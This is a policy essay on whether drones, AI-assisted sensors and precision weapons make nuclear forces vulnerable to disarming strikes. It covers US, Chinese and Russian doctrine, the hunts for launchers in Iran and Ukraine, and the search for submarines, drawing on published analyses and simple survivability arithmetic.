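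On August 5, 2026, Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told a conference in Omaha that the current review would look for "rationally employable, limited options". Liang (2026) explains in *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* that this probably means more short-range, lower-yield nuclear weapons for regional wars. NBC News reported the same day that the review would also play down damage limitation. Colby came close to conceding that the United States cannot disarm China, which Washington has refused for years to say formally. He said that "nobody's going to be in a position where they can absolutely dominate".

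If the report is right, it is good news for crisis stability, but Beijing has reasons to discount it. Panda told Breaking Defense that Washington is only postponing the question of whether to stay ahead of Russia and China at once, and that it won't stop maintaining damage-limitation forces against either. Liang notes that Congress has meanwhile funded the reopening of missile tubes on submarines and told the Pentagon to plan for putting more warheads on land-based missiles. Chinese planners will give more weight to the missile tubes than to a speech, because the tubes will still be there after the next election.

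The limited options bring a separate danger. Admiral Richard Correll, head of US Strategic Command, said a greater variety of launchers would create "ambiguity" about which American weapons are in the region, which he expects to act as a deterrent. It would also mean that China could not tell whether an incoming missile was nuclear, and some of those missiles might be heading for bases that hold Chinese nuclear weapons.

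China's doctrine seems to reject preemption. A November 2025 government white paper repeated China's pledge never to use nuclear weapons first, but Liang (2026) compares that pledge with US intelligence that China has loaded missiles into a third of the silos at its new bases. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate that China has about 600 warheads, and the Pentagon expects it to have more than 1,000 by 2030.

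At two warheads per silo, a Chinese attack on all 450 American silos would take 900 warheads, 50% more than China owns, and would leave the American submarines at sea untouched. Even in 2030, such a strike would use up nearly all of China's warheads. Independent analysts have counted about 320 new Chinese silos. As long as the United States cannot tell which are empty, it needs about 640 warheads to cover them, more than a third of the roughly 1,800 it deploys. The silos therefore make much more sense as protection against a first strike than as preparation for one. This fits the argument in *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026), based on Chinese sources, that Beijing has always sized its force to its main adversary and that the adversary has changed. This evidence does not rule out a more ambitious purpose later, particularly against American bases in Asia, which are far fewer and less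 hardened than silos.

*Untangling the Nuclear Knot* (Zhao, 2026), a study by a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, examines why China and the United States are so suspicious of each other's nuclear strategy. Each government regards its own moves as reactions to the other's. According to Zhao, mainstream Chinese analysts judge a state's nuclear strategy by whether it uses nuclear weapons against non-nuclear threats and whether it aims to win a nuclear war. They believe the United States does both, and they take its talk of damage limitation as confirmation. American officials see damage limitation as a sensible use of superior forces. They worry that China, if it were losing a conventional war, would threaten nuclear use to make the United States back down.

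Zhao asks both governments to stop defaulting to the worst interpretation of each other. This is sensible advice for diplomats but harder for generals to follow, because they may lose their whole force if they wrongly trust the enemy, whereas if they wrongly distrust it they only overspend, at least until a crisis comes.

Chinese fears extend to conventional weapons. *The Science of Military Strategy*, a 2013 textbook from China's Academy of Military Sciences, warned that American long-range conventional strikes on Chinese nuclear missiles would put Beijing in a passive position, where it would have to break its no-first-use pledge or lose its deterrent. Lora Saalman, who studies Chinese military writing, argued in 2018 that the writers worry about autonomous and stealthy American systems mostly because China might fail to notice an attack. In Schelling's terms, they fear mistaking an attacking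 aircraft for a seagull, and a military with that fear will tolerate more false alarms.

Policy on autonomous weapons barely addresses this problem. The US directive lets a munition search Chinese territory for launchers if senior officials approve it. China told UN talks in 2022 that it would ban only "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, a category so narrow that it would exclude a launcher-hunting drone with a working off switch. China's 2025 white paper goes further, calling for human control of "all relevant weapons systems", as Arms Control Association's *Engaging the Younger Generations* records, but it does not specify how close that control must be. In its 2022 nuclear review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for decisions on nuclear use. Perry World House, a University of Pennsylvania institute, observes that governments find it easy to disavow an algorithm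 that launches nuclear weapons, though they have made no formal commitments. A pledge about launching nuclear weapons would not restrict a conventional drone sent to destroy them.

### Russia and NATO

On November 19, 2024, Vladimir Putin approved a new edition of Russia's nuclear doctrine. The 2020 edition had listed a ballistic missile launch against Russia as a possible ground for nuclear use. Under the new edition, reliable information that aircraft, cruise missiles, drones or hypersonic weapons have taken off in a massed attack and are crossing the Russian border could also be grounds. The new edition also lowers the threshold for nuclear use in response to a conventional invasion, from a threat to the existence of the state to a "critical threat" to its sovereignty or territory.

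The border clause describes nuclear first use, but not necessarily preemption, since the attack would already be under way. It also does not mention the enemy's nuclear forces as the target. It most resembles launch on warning, except that the warning may concern weapons that carry no nuclear warheads. Radar can count drones and track them across a border without revealing what they carry or who picks their targets. A swarm sent to wear down air defences might therefore look like the first wave of a disarming strike.

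The war in Ukraine has tested these words repeatedly. One night in March 2025 Russia reported shooting down 337 Ukrainian drones, which would ordinarily count as a massed launch, but it did not respond with nuclear weapons. That June, Ukraine attacked Russian bombers with drones launched from lorries inside Russia. These drones didn't cross the border in flight, but they hit part of Russia's nuclear force, and another clause covers attacks on sites whose loss would disrupt nuclear retaliation. Russia again answered with conventional weapons. Its restraint doesn't contradict the doctrine, which lists conditions under which Russia *may* use nuclear weapons, but an analyst should read these clauses as threats that Moscow applies with great discretion. The analyst shouldn't assume the same restraint towards a NATO attack, because the United States, unlike Ukraine, can follow up a drone raid with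 nuclear missiles.

Moscow also has real forces to consider. Britain and Germany agreed in May 2025 to develop a conventional missile with a range of more than 2,000 kilometres, enough to reach nuclear bases in western Russia. Its makers may intend it for ammunition depots and headquarters, but Russian planners will look at what it can reach. The United States has similar worries. After the Ukrainian raid, US Strategic Command drew up new requirements for protecting its own forces against drones, according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers*.

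Russia opposes any new treaty on autonomous weapons and holds that existing humanitarian law is enough. NATO has general principles for the responsible use of AI but leaves weapons policy to its members. Britain promises human political control of its nuclear weapons whatever AI it uses in its strategic systems. Like the positions of the United States and China, these do not address the main risk, because the Russian clause depends on the size and course of an attack. Replacing remote pilots with software would not affect whether the clause applies, unless software allowed NATO to launch many more drones at once.

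### The case for counterforce and the case against

Supporters of counterforce begin with deterrence. *Trump's nuclear review* (Creedon, Edelman and colleagues, 2026), written entirely by veterans of earlier reviews, argues that the United States must threaten what enemy leaders value most. It says American intelligence has reportedly found for fifty years that this means the regime, its secret police, its arms industry and its key forces, including the nuclear ones. It adds that Americans are fooling themselves if they assume that whatever would deter an American would also deter Putin or Xi Jinping. Outsiders can't check the intelligence. Even if it is right, it supports the ability to destroy those things in retaliation and does not by itself require striking first.

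The argument from allies depends more on preemption. As Acton and Panda explain it, Estonia will believe an American promise to fight a nuclear war on its behalf only if American leaders think the United States could survive one. They also report critics' reply that allies who doubt the United States do so because of its politics, and that a larger arsenal would not reassure them. This reply is strong now that an American president has threatened Denmark's territory.

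Counterforce could also save lives if nuclear war comes anyway, because fewer warheads would arrive. Even saving one city in ten would be worth a great deal. A strategy aimed at weapons is also easier to defend morally than one aimed at cities. Critics of counterforce sometimes give these points too little attention.

The Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) counters that the requirement makes nuclear war more likely, since Russia and China have reason to launch sooner if they expect to lose their missiles on the ground. It also blames damage limitation for decades of larger arsenals. Acton and Panda describe critics who also consider the effort futile, because an enemy can always hide or build more missiles.

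The objection that counterforce is futile is weaker than the one about early launch. It may hold for Russia, but the critics who raise it say only "perhaps" of North Korea, and better sensors could change the answer elsewhere. The objection about early launch would get stronger as sensors improved. Suppose counterforce would cut the deaths in a nuclear war by a fifth. More people would still die on average if it made such a war more than a quarter more likely, for instance by raising the chance over some period from 1% to 1.3%. Supporters believe that counterforce lowers that chance through deterrence, while critics believe that it raises it. Nobody can measure the risk of nuclear war finely enough to show which side is right, and Acton and Panda decline to settle the dispute for much the same reason.

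The dispute changes somewhat when the weapons are conventional. Acton and Panda note that advanced non-nuclear strike forces could relieve some of the pressure on the American nuclear arsenal. A drone that destroys a launcher also kills far fewer bystanders than a nuclear warhead would. A president might therefore order a drone strike in a crisis in which no president would order a nuclear one, and the target state would still lose its launcher.

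## Missile launchers and bombers on land

Almost any armed drone can wreck a mobile launcher if it gets close enough, but the attacker first has to detect an object that might be a launcher, identify it, track it and assign a weapon to it. After the strike, it has to confirm the hit. In the survival formula for the 40 launchers, detecting, identifying and tracking make up f, while assigning and hitting make up k. If each of these five steps works 90% of the time, the attacker destroys 59% of the launchers and about 16 survive. To destroy 81%, as the formula predicts when f and k are both 0.9, each step has to work about 96% of the time.

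### From detection to confirmation

Radar satellites do much of the detecting because they can see through cloud and darkness. The political scientists Lieber and Press (2017) write in *The New Era of Counterforce* that better data processing lets the type of radar most of these satellites carry detect moving vehicles, which it could not do until recently. Private companies are adding coverage. Defense One's *‘Hybrid constellations’ are making it hard for militaries to hide* (2026) reports that the American firm Vantor plans a fleet that could photograph any place on Earth every 15 minutes, though photographs still need daylight and a clear sky.

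Nearly all the truck-sized objects found in a search for mobile missile launchers are ordinary trucks. Suppose there are 40 launchers among 10,000 vehicles, and a recognition program correctly flags 95% of the launchers but also flags 1% of the other vehicles. It would flag 38 launchers and about 100 ordinary trucks, so nearly three-quarters of the flagged vehicles would not be launchers. Among a million vehicles, the same program would wrongly flag about 10,000 trucks.

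Better software reduces these false alarms, but the defender can cause new ones with decoys. Paul Bracken, who teaches strategy at Yale, doubts that any one sensor will be enough. His paper *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) proposes combining many kinds of evidence, such as drone video, hacked computers, phone tracking and informers' reports, and letting AI decide where to look next. A plywood launcher that looks real on camera would then also have to look real on radar and arrive with a plausible convoy.

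Tracking means following the launcher until a weapon arrives. At 40 kilometres an hour, a launcher can be almost 7 kilometres away ten minutes after the last sighting. Its size helps the attacker by limiting where it can go. The Soviet SS-25 weighed more than 100 tons (Long and Green, 2015, *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*), so it mostly had to stay on roads. If the launcher is on a single road, the attacker has to search about 13 kilometres of road instead of 140 square kilometres of country.

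Horowitz raises a harder problem: a disarming strike requires the attacker to track all the launchers at the same time. If the attacker sees each of 40 launchers 90% of the time, and the gaps are independent, it sees all 40 at once only 1.5% of the time. Even at 99%, it sees them all only about two-thirds of the time.

Assigning weapons to targets used to be slow. Long and Green cite a 1988 analysis which found that new procedures could cut the time needed to retarget ten American Minuteman missiles to just under 12 minutes. Software can now match weapons to targets in seconds, so the remaining delay is the time it takes for commanders to approve a strike and for the weapon to reach its target. Horowitz thinks the launchers would have moved before the weapon arrived. He adds that anyone who assumes there would be no delay is putting a lot of faith in uncertain technology.

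A typical cruise missile takes about an hour to fly 800 kilometres, while a loitering munition already overhead may reach a launcher in only a minute or two and can correct its aim if the launcher has moved. But the munition has to wait over enemy territory, where air defences can shoot it down and its presence reveals that the attacker is searching for launchers.

The attacker needs to confirm that a target was destroyed to decide whether to fire again, and leaders need to know this to estimate how much retaliation to expect. Software has probably improved this step least. A burnt decoy can look much like a burnt launcher, and cameras can't see through a collapsed tunnel entrance.

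### When the radio links fail

Jamming mostly breaks the links between these steps. A remote pilot who loses the video picture in the last kilometre will usually miss. In Ukraine, both sides have responded with drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming can't affect, and with software that locks on to a target the pilot has picked and flies the last stretch without the pilot. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS, reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation had raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to 70–80%. A similar gain against launchers would greatly increase k. But a person still finds and chooses the target, so the drone is semi-autonomous under the US directive and f doesn't change.

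Launchers are often hundreds of kilometres behind the front, too far for a drone to be controlled by cable, and jamming may cut off a drone's radio link for much of its flight. A munition that can search by itself has an advantage in these conditions because it can detect, identify and attack a target without a communications link. But it has to rely on a small sensor and a small computer, and it can't receive outside intelligence, such as whether the lorry below left a missile base an hour ago. It also can't report what it hit while its link is jammed, so even if it destroys the launcher, the attacker may be unsure that it did.

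A defender may gain more by attacking the sensor network than by jamming individual drones. The Cipher Brief describes how combining radar and optical images threatens mobile missiles, but warns that such systems rely heavily on data networks and satellite communications.

### What the models assume

Lieber and Press argue that computers have undermined both hardening and hiding. In 1985 a warhead from an American submarine had a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo. By 2017 the best one had an 80% chance, and most of the remaining failures came from missiles that broke down rather than missed. (A policy brief on the article, the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, puts the chance at about 90%, which fits the higher missile reliability that the two scholars consider more realistic.)

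The main cause of failure has shifted from warheads missing to missiles breaking down, so an attacker can now send several warheads at each silo. A near miss throws up debris that can destroy the next warhead, but a missile that fails early does not get in the way. In the model, two warheads per silo would have left 42 of 200 silos standing in 1985. By 2017 they would leave roughly none, provided the attacker can quickly replace missiles that fail during launch.

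Greater accuracy also threatens mobile launchers, because most of them spend peacetime in shelters at garrisons. As those shelters become easier to destroy, the launchers' survival depends more on leaving the garrison in a crisis and hiding. Lieber and Press tested how well launchers could hide by modelling an American-led hunt for them in North Korea.

| Sensors | Roads they can see | What has to be true |
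|---|---|---|
| Radar satellites | 90% on an average usable pass, with as little as 24 minutes between passes | The United States and its allies share their satellite data |
| Four large drones, 80 km outside the border | 54%, continuously | The drones stay on station throughout |
| Four stealthy drones inside the country | 84%, within five minutes' flight | They survive, and other sensors tell them where to look |
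| Both groups of drones | 97% | All of the above for drones |

The percentages describe visible roads, so they don't account for launchers hidden in tunnels. The calculation also leaves out decoys. Even if f were 0.97 and every shot destroyed its target, the chance of destroying all 40 launchers would be about 30%.

Lieber and Press expect countermeasures but think the side searching for launchers will usually win, because it tends to be richer and because hiding has drawbacks. A launcher that keeps radio silence may miss its orders, and one that avoids the coast has less room to hide. Their argument is persuasive for North Korea, which is small and poor, but weaker for China, which has more territory and can also attack the satellites used to find launchers.

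They also modelled strikes on five hardened sites in North Korea. Ten large warheads exploding at ground level would kill millions of people across the peninsula, mostly through fallout. Twenty very small warheads exploding higher up would kill about as many people as conventional operations might. Greater accuracy could therefore make it easier for a president to order a strike, even a nuclear one, and conventional drones might have a similar effect.

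China has long lived with a vulnerable force. In *Living with Uncertainty* (2020), the Chinese arms control scholar Wu Riqiang modelled its ability to retaliate against the Soviet Union in 1984 and the United States in 2000 and 2010, and found it far from assured. Wu concludes that Beijing sets a very low bar for effective deterrence. Applying the threshold rule mechanically could therefore mislead, since Beijing had a lot to lose by waiting, yet kept its warheads off most of its missiles and promised not to strike first.

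CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* applies Wu's model to China's force in 2025 and to a larger one in 2035. It uses Wu's detection probabilities and assumes that in a crisis the launchers would drive to underground sites away from their garrisons, which gives American sensors several opportunities to spot them. If the force is at its peacetime alert level, very few launchers survive an American strike. If the larger force is on high alert, at most 22 launchers survive, with fewer than 30 working warheads between them. Two or three more missiles survive in the new silos.

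If each arriving warhead destroys a tenth of what is left, as assumed earlier, thirty warheads would still destroy 96% of the attacker's value. Without missile defences, Washington's threshold for striking first would remain at about 0.96. CSIS also doubts that the United States could carry out the strike without unacceptable drawbacks. The strike would use up too many of the warheads the United States needs against Russia, US conventional cruise missiles could not reach the deepest silo fields, and US drones could not circle over China without control of the air.

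The gap between peacetime and high alert is more worrying than the figure of 22. China can save many launchers by dispersing them early, but the United States may then think it is losing its chance to destroy them. Bracken writes that no country has ever fully dispersed its mobile missiles and that doing so could provoke a preemptive strike. Long and Green warn that signs of dispersal would open dangerous windows of opportunity for Washington. Sensors good enough to watch the launchers leave could create both dangers, even without autonomous weapons.

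### From the Scud hunt to Iran

In 1991, American aircraft flew about 1,500 sorties against Iraq's mobile Scud launchers without a confirmed kill. Sceptics of counterforce have cited this failure ever since.

Long and Green consider the hunt for Iraq's Scuds a poor guide to a hunt for nuclear missiles. Before the war, American intelligence had studied Soviet launchers closely but had done almost nothing to learn where the Scuds hid. Iraq sent its orders by landline and courier, which left few radio signals to intercept, and Long and Green doubt that a government would control nuclear weapons that way. Scuds were also much smaller than intercontinental missiles. Their conventional warheads posed a limited threat, so pilots took few risks to find the launchers. Finally, the attackers did not use nuclear missiles, which would have needed only an approximate location for each target.

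The last argument does not apply to drones, because a small drone has to find the vehicle itself, while a nuclear warhead can wreck a soft vehicle some kilometres from where it explodes. The point about couriers is also weaker than it looks, since a state that fears American eavesdropping may accept slower orders. Much of the Cold War record is still secret. A declassified history shows that Washington wanted to be able to destroy at least 50–75% of Soviet mobile missiles, but not whether it achieved this. Even destroying 50–75% of 40 launchers would leave 10 to 20.

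Israel's campaign against Iran in June 2025 was closer to the kind of hunt Long and Green have in mind. According to CSIS, Israel had spent years preparing, infiltrated Iran's military and smuggled attack drones into the country. Israel claims to have destroyed 120 launchers, a third of Iran's force, and to have prevented a planned barrage of 1,000 missiles. Iran's first two waves contained 150 missiles, and the next waves contained only tens.

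Iran's fire therefore fell by much more than its number of launchers. Many of the surviving launchers must have stopped firing, perhaps because their crews were hiding, their commanders were dead or rubble had blocked their tunnels. Iran may also have been saving missiles. Such a lull greatly helps a city under conventional attack, but it helps far less against nuclear missiles, because crews in hiding can fire later and Iran had already fired 150 missiles before the lull began.

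The 2026 war with Iran was a much larger test. It began on February 28, and a preliminary peace deal was in place by mid-June (Sullivan, 2026, *Has Trump achieved his goals in the war with Iran?*). The Soufan Center (2026) counts more than 13,000 targets struck in the first five weeks, many of them connected with missiles and drones. Yet about half of Iran's launchers were still intact, according to American intelligence (Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues, *US intelligence assesses Iran maintains significant missile launching capability, sources say*).

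Israel had claimed that about 60% of the launchers were destroyed or blocked. Israeli officials later estimated that about 25% were still operational, not counting buried ones, according to Ynetnews' *Iran still has half its missile launchers despite weeks of strikes*. The American and Israeli estimates may be partly compatible, because a launcher trapped behind rubble still exists but can't fire until someone digs it out.

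By early May, a CIA analysis put the surviving share of Iran's mobile launchers at about 75%, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Either Iran had recovered and repaired many launchers or the April estimate was too low. Iran's decades of investment in deep tunnels made it nearly impossible to assess the damage, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Iran still has thousands of missiles despite war, US intelligence says* reports that officials were still having trouble counting Iran's missiles in November and that Iran may have up to 2,500 left.

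A disarming strike is risky if the attacker cannot tell how many launchers survived it. The attackers bombed Iran daily for five weeks, and their estimates of what survived still ranged from a quarter to three-quarters. For a force of 40 nuclear launchers, that range would mean 10 to 30 survivors, and the president would not know the actual number.

Launchers in a long conventional war also reveal themselves by firing, which makes them easier to hunt than they would be before a first strike. A nuclear launcher that has never fired in combat reveals much less. Russian crews fire Iskanders, short-range missiles that can carry nuclear warheads, from the border region week after week, which gives Ukraine many chances to learn their habits. In June 2025 Ukraine's general staff said it had caught several Iskander launchers near the Russian town of Klintsy as they prepared to fire at Kyiv, destroying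 one and probably damaging two more. Ukraine continued the hunt in 2026.

Iran also had no nuclear weapons, so Israel and the United States could accept that many launchers would survive. Against a nuclear state they would have needed to do far better, though they would also have taken greater risks and might have used nuclear weapons themselves. The Iranian campaigns are therefore good evidence that conventional forces can wear down a large launcher force, but not that they could eliminate a nuclear one before it fires.

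Even gradually wearing down a nuclear force may be dangerous. Suppose a nuclear state fighting a conventional war loses 5% of its remaining nuclear launchers each day. After two weeks it has about half of them left. Its leaders know they will have fewer the next day, so waiting becomes increasingly risky. The attacker may not intend to destroy nuclear weapons. China's DF-26 missile can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead, and a drone sent to destroy conventionally armed missiles could easily destroy a nuclear-armed one.

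### Operation Spider Web

For bombers parked on an airfield, f is close to 1, so their survival depends on warning.

On June 1, 2025, Ukraine attacked several Russian air bases with 117 small drones that it had hidden in lorries. Its security service, the SBU, had spent 18 months preparing the raid, which it called Operation Spider Web. The SBU claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, including bombers and radar warning aircraft. American officials told Reuters that the drones had hit about 20 aircraft and destroyed about 10, and analysts who studied satellite images and video found about a dozen wrecked or badly damaged bombers.

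CSIS cites a much higher estimate, that Ukraine may have damaged or destroyed up to 70% of Russia's operational strategic bombers. That figure assumes that Ukraine's count is roughly right and that many Russian bombers were already unable to fly. The lower figures are more credible for aircraft destroyed, because burnt-out bombers are easy to see in satellite images. Lighter damage is harder to see, so the number of aircraft hit could well be higher.

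The drones had little autonomy. President Zelensky said each had its own operator, and the pilots steered them remotely over Russia's mobile phone network. According to the SBU, if a drone lost its signal, software took over and followed a planned route. Ukrainian accounts also describe a recognition program that engineers had trained on old Soviet bombers in a museum. Nobody has published how many drones finished the attack by themselves, but people had chosen the bases and the types of aircraft long before.

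The raid succeeded mainly because the drones were launched so close to their targets. A crew on alert might have 10 to 30 minutes to get a bomber away from an incoming missile, but it has a few minutes at most when a drone is released a few kilometres from the runway, and missile-warning radars will not detect the drone. The SBU got the drones that close by smuggling them, and the raid would have worked with no software beyond an ordinary autopilot.

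Software could matter more in another raid. Russia has since shut down mobile internet across whole regions to hinder drones, which would cut off the video that remote pilots need. A recognition program can also find a parked bomber much more easily than a launcher in a forest, because the bomber is huge, has a distinctive shape and stands in a known place. Without pilots, an attacker could use many more drones at once. In the near term, autonomous drones therefore threaten bombers parked in the open more than any other nuclear forces on land.

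The raid did serious damage but did not endanger Russia's second-strike capability, because most of Russia's deployed warheads are on land-based missiles and submarines. Russia could also have used those missiles if it had believed the raid was the start of a larger attack.

### What autonomy contributed

On the public evidence, none of these campaigns depended on a weapon that chose its own targets. In June 2025 Israel relied on spies, aircraft and years of preparation. In 2026 the United States and Israel also relied on a very large number of strikes. Ukraine relied on smugglers and remote pilots, with software as a backup.

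Image-sorting software may have contributed more, but its contribution is much harder to detect from public information. Since 2017, American forces have been developing a program called Maven to pick out objects in drone video and other imagery. If such a program led analysts to a launcher they would otherwise have missed, the public record would probably show only that an aircraft destroyed it.

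To judge whether a rival's launchers are becoming more vulnerable, an analyst should pay less attention to the number of attack drones than to sensors that can stay near garrisons and tunnel entrances. Attack drones become much more important once those sensors exist, particularly if they can keep working under jamming. Control of the air also matters. Israel and the United States could send drones and aircraft over Iran day after day, but no country could do the same over Russia or China without a major war.

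Governments that could be targeted may not draw these distinctions. CSIS expects that Israel's campaign could make Beijing more suspicious of new precision weapons that the United States and its allies deploy in Asia. Chinese planners who have seen launchers destroyed in Iran and bombers destroyed in Russia have reason to move their own launchers out of garrison earlier in a crisis.

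## Ballistic-missile submarines

Seawater stops radar and nearly all radio waves, so the satellites and drones that search for launchers on land cannot detect a submarine at depth. Submarines are also not confined to roads, and American missile submarines can patrol tens of millions of square kilometres of the Atlantic and Pacific. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, considers them so hard to find that the US Navy does not need to guard them with other warships.

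An Ohio-class submarine typically carries about 90 warheads on 20 missiles. If each arriving warhead destroys a tenth of the attacker's remaining value, as assumed for the 40 launchers, one surviving submarine could destroy more than 99.9% of the total, and the attacker's threshold for striking first would stay at almost exactly 1. To lower that threshold, the attacker would have to sink every submarine at sea at about the same time. If eight were at sea and the attacker had an independent 90% chance of sinking each, it would sink all eight only 43% of the time.

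Submarines in port lack this protection. In December 2025 Ukraine said that one of its underwater drones had hit a Russian attack submarine moored at Novorossiysk, though Russia denied any damage.

Russian and Chinese submarine ports are close to American allies, who can watch the submarines leave. Both countries therefore keep their missile submarines mostly in bastions, which are nearby seas that they defend with aircraft, ships and attack submarines. Russia probably uses the Barents Sea and the Sea of Okhotsk, among others, and China probably uses the South China Sea and the Yellow Sea.

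### How navies find submarines

Passive sonar listens for the noise of a submarine's machinery and propeller. It doesn't reveal the listener, but from one position it shows only the direction of the sound, so the listener has to manoeuvre to work out the distance. Submarines have become so quiet that they occasionally collide, as the British missile submarine *Vanguard* and the French missile submarine *Le Triomphant* did in the Atlantic in 2009.

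Active sonar sends out a pulse of sound and listens for the echo, which works even against a silent submarine. But the submarine can usually hear the pulse from much farther away than the hunter can hear the echo, so it has a chance to turn away.

Some methods of detecting submarines do not use sound. A steel hull distorts the Earth's magnetic field, but the distortion shrinks with roughly the cube of the distance. A magnetic sensor a thousand times more sensitive would therefore detect the hull only ten times farther away, even without interference from waves and rocks. A moving submarine also leaves a wake, and in some conditions radar satellites can detect the wake's effects on the surface. Stefanick finds no evidence that this works reliably against a missile submarine, which moves slowly at great depth.

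All these methods produce false alarms. Suppose a network of sensors tests its data for a submarine a million times an hour and is wrong once in 100,000 tests. It would raise 240 false alarms a day, and an aircraft or a ship might have to check each one. If the operators make the sensors less sensitive, the network will miss more submarines. Tracking software can also string several false alarms together into the path of a submarine that doesn't exist.

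Hunters can avoid much of this by waiting at chokepoints, the narrow passages that submarines have to use. *Invisible nuclear-armed submarines, or transparent oceans?* (Cote, 2019) describes arrays of thousands of microphones that point upward from the deep seabed. In passages reproduced on the blog Submarine Matters (2019), Cote explains that each microphone covers a zone only about 20 miles wide at the surface, but any submarine crossing that zone comes within a few miles of the microphone. Such an array can detect even the quietest submarines in a passage like the Luzon Strait, south of Taiwan. The detection is brief, so something else has to track the submarine afterwards, and the arrays cannot cover a whole ocean.

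The most reliable method is to follow a submarine from its port and never lose it. American attack submarines did this to Soviet missile submarines during the Cold War. Admiral David Jeremiah, who had commanded the Pacific Fleet, recalled that the navy could "do a body count and know exactly where they were". Being underwater therefore does not by itself make missile submarines safe. But the American boats were much quieter than their targets and could move faster without being detected. Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain such an advantage over Russia or China.

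### How quickly a submarine disappears

Suppose a hunter loses contact with a submarine, which then moves away at 10 kilometres an hour in an unknown direction. After *t* hours it could be anywhere in a circle with a radius of 10*t* kilometres. A sensor that detects everything within *r* kilometres covers a circle of radius *r*, so the number of sensors needed to cover the whole area is

(10*t*/*r*)²

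| Time since last contact | Area the submarine could be in | Sensors needed if each detects to 1 km | Sensors needed if each detects to 10 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 314 km² | 100 | 1 |
| 6 hours | 11,300 km² | 3,600 | 36 |
| 1 day | 181,000 km² | 57,600 | 576 |
| 1 week | 8.9 million km² | 2.8 million | 28,000 |

The formula assumes open water and sensors that never miss. It also ignores the gaps between circles, so the real numbers would be higher except where land limits the submarine's movement.

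John Gower, a retired British rear admiral, made a similar estimate in *Concerning SSBN Vulnerability*, published in 2016 by the British think tank BASIC. Until late 2014 he was responsible for the annual report on the vulnerability of Britain's nuclear force. He assumed a search area of 4.5 million square nautical miles in the North Atlantic and Norwegian Sea, and a detection range of 1 kilometre, which he called generous. On these assumptions, covering the area would take nearly 5 million underwater drones.

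A navy could use fewer drones if they moved. A drone that travels at 5 kilometres an hour and detects to 1 kilometre on either side searches 240 square kilometres a day. About 64,000 of them could search Gower's area, some 15 million square kilometres, in a day. The submarine's movement would carry it past more drones, which might halve the number needed, but the submarine can also move into water that the drones have already searched. According to Stefanick, reaching a 95% chance of finding a moving submarine by random search takes about three times as long as finding a stationary one by orderly search. These figures fit Gower's judgement that an open-ocean search would need at least "high tens of thousands" of drones, which he considered unworkable.

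Blocking a chokepoint would take far fewer drones. Gower estimated that a barrier across the two routes from Britain's submarine base to deep water, north and south of Ireland, would take several hundred drones, or around a thousand with a more realistic detection range of 500 metres. But those waters are noisy and close to the British coast, and trawlers would scoop up many of the drones. The Soviet Union stationed intelligence ships and submarines there for much of the Cold War and, by his account, failed to detect the British submarines going in and out.

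### What drones add and where they fall short

The United States had 50 attack submarines in 2022, compared with 96 in 1985. Each costs billions of dollars and carries more than a hundred people, so an admiral may hesitate to send one into a defended bastion. Drones cost far less and have no crew, so a navy can build more of them, accept losses and keep watch where it would not risk a submarine. Underwater gliders, drones that move by changing their buoyancy, can stay at sea for months.

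But gliders manage only about 1 kilometre an hour. Doubling a drone's speed takes about eight times the power, so the battery lasts an eighth as long and carries the drone a quarter as far. *China's Undersea Strategy*, Horowitz's (2026) testimony to a US congressional commission, lists Australia's Ghost Shark drone with a speed of 13 kilometres an hour and a range of 1,600 kilometres. Even if it could hold that speed over its full range, it would run out of power in about five days. American missile submarines stay at sea for more than two months and can travel nearly three times as fast. A drone that speeds up also makes more noise, which drowns out the sounds it is listening for. And a small hull has no room for the long rows of microphones that detect sound best.

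Several slow drones could locate a submarine together by each reporting the direction of a sound, so that the bearings cross at the submarine, but they would have to communicate. Sound takes 50 seconds to travel 75 kilometres underwater and carries little data, while drones must surface to send a radio message. Either method may reveal them. For these reasons, Stefanick thinks drones are unlikely to be able to trail missile submarines reliably and secretly in the next decade or two.

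Better software could remove part of this problem. In 2016 Gower pointed out that drones had to send their data to people for analysis, and he did not expect this to change with the next generation. AI has improved enormously since then, and a drone may soon be able to recognise a submarine by itself. But a president planning a disarming strike would need to know that a drone was still behind every enemy submarine, so the drones would still have to report back. If a drone kept silent and attacked on a timer or at a prearranged signal, the president would not know whether it was still following its submarine.

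Drones and sensors can also protect submarines. Suppose an American attack submarine in a bastion has a 1% chance each day of finding a missile submarine, while the defender's sensors have a 4% chance each day of finding the attack submarine. The defender will then make the first detection about 80% of the time, and it can improve those odds by adding sensors. If the attack submarine starts trailing its target, the missile submarine can lead it over a field of friendly sensors, which Cold War analysts called "delousing". Stefanick argues that new technology will help the side protecting submarines more than the side hunting them, because sensors are easier to install and maintain close to home.

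### Will the oceans become transparent?

Gower wrote his article in reply to an earlier BASIC paper in which the journalist David Hambling argued that drones would soon make missile submarines easy to find. Later that year, Gates (2016) sided with Gower in *Is the SSBN Deterrent Vulnerable to Autonomous Drones?* He argued that few of the sensors a drone can carry would detect a deeply submerged submarine, and that those few have very short ranges. Even with many drones, he wrote, the chance of finding a submarine in so large an ocean is "negligible". He allowed that drones might help other anti-submarine forces.

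Both men's arguments depend on detection range. If a drone could detect a submarine at 10 kilometres instead of 1, about 6,400 moving drones could search Gower's area in a day instead of 64,000. That would be extremely expensive but no longer absurd. Much of the later debate is about whether ranges will grow that far.

Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues at the Australian National University concluded in *Transparent Oceans?* (2020) that the oceans are likely, and from some perspectives very likely, to become transparent by the 2050s. Progress in hiding submarines would lower the probability of detection only from "very likely" (about 90% on their scale) to "likely" (about 78%).

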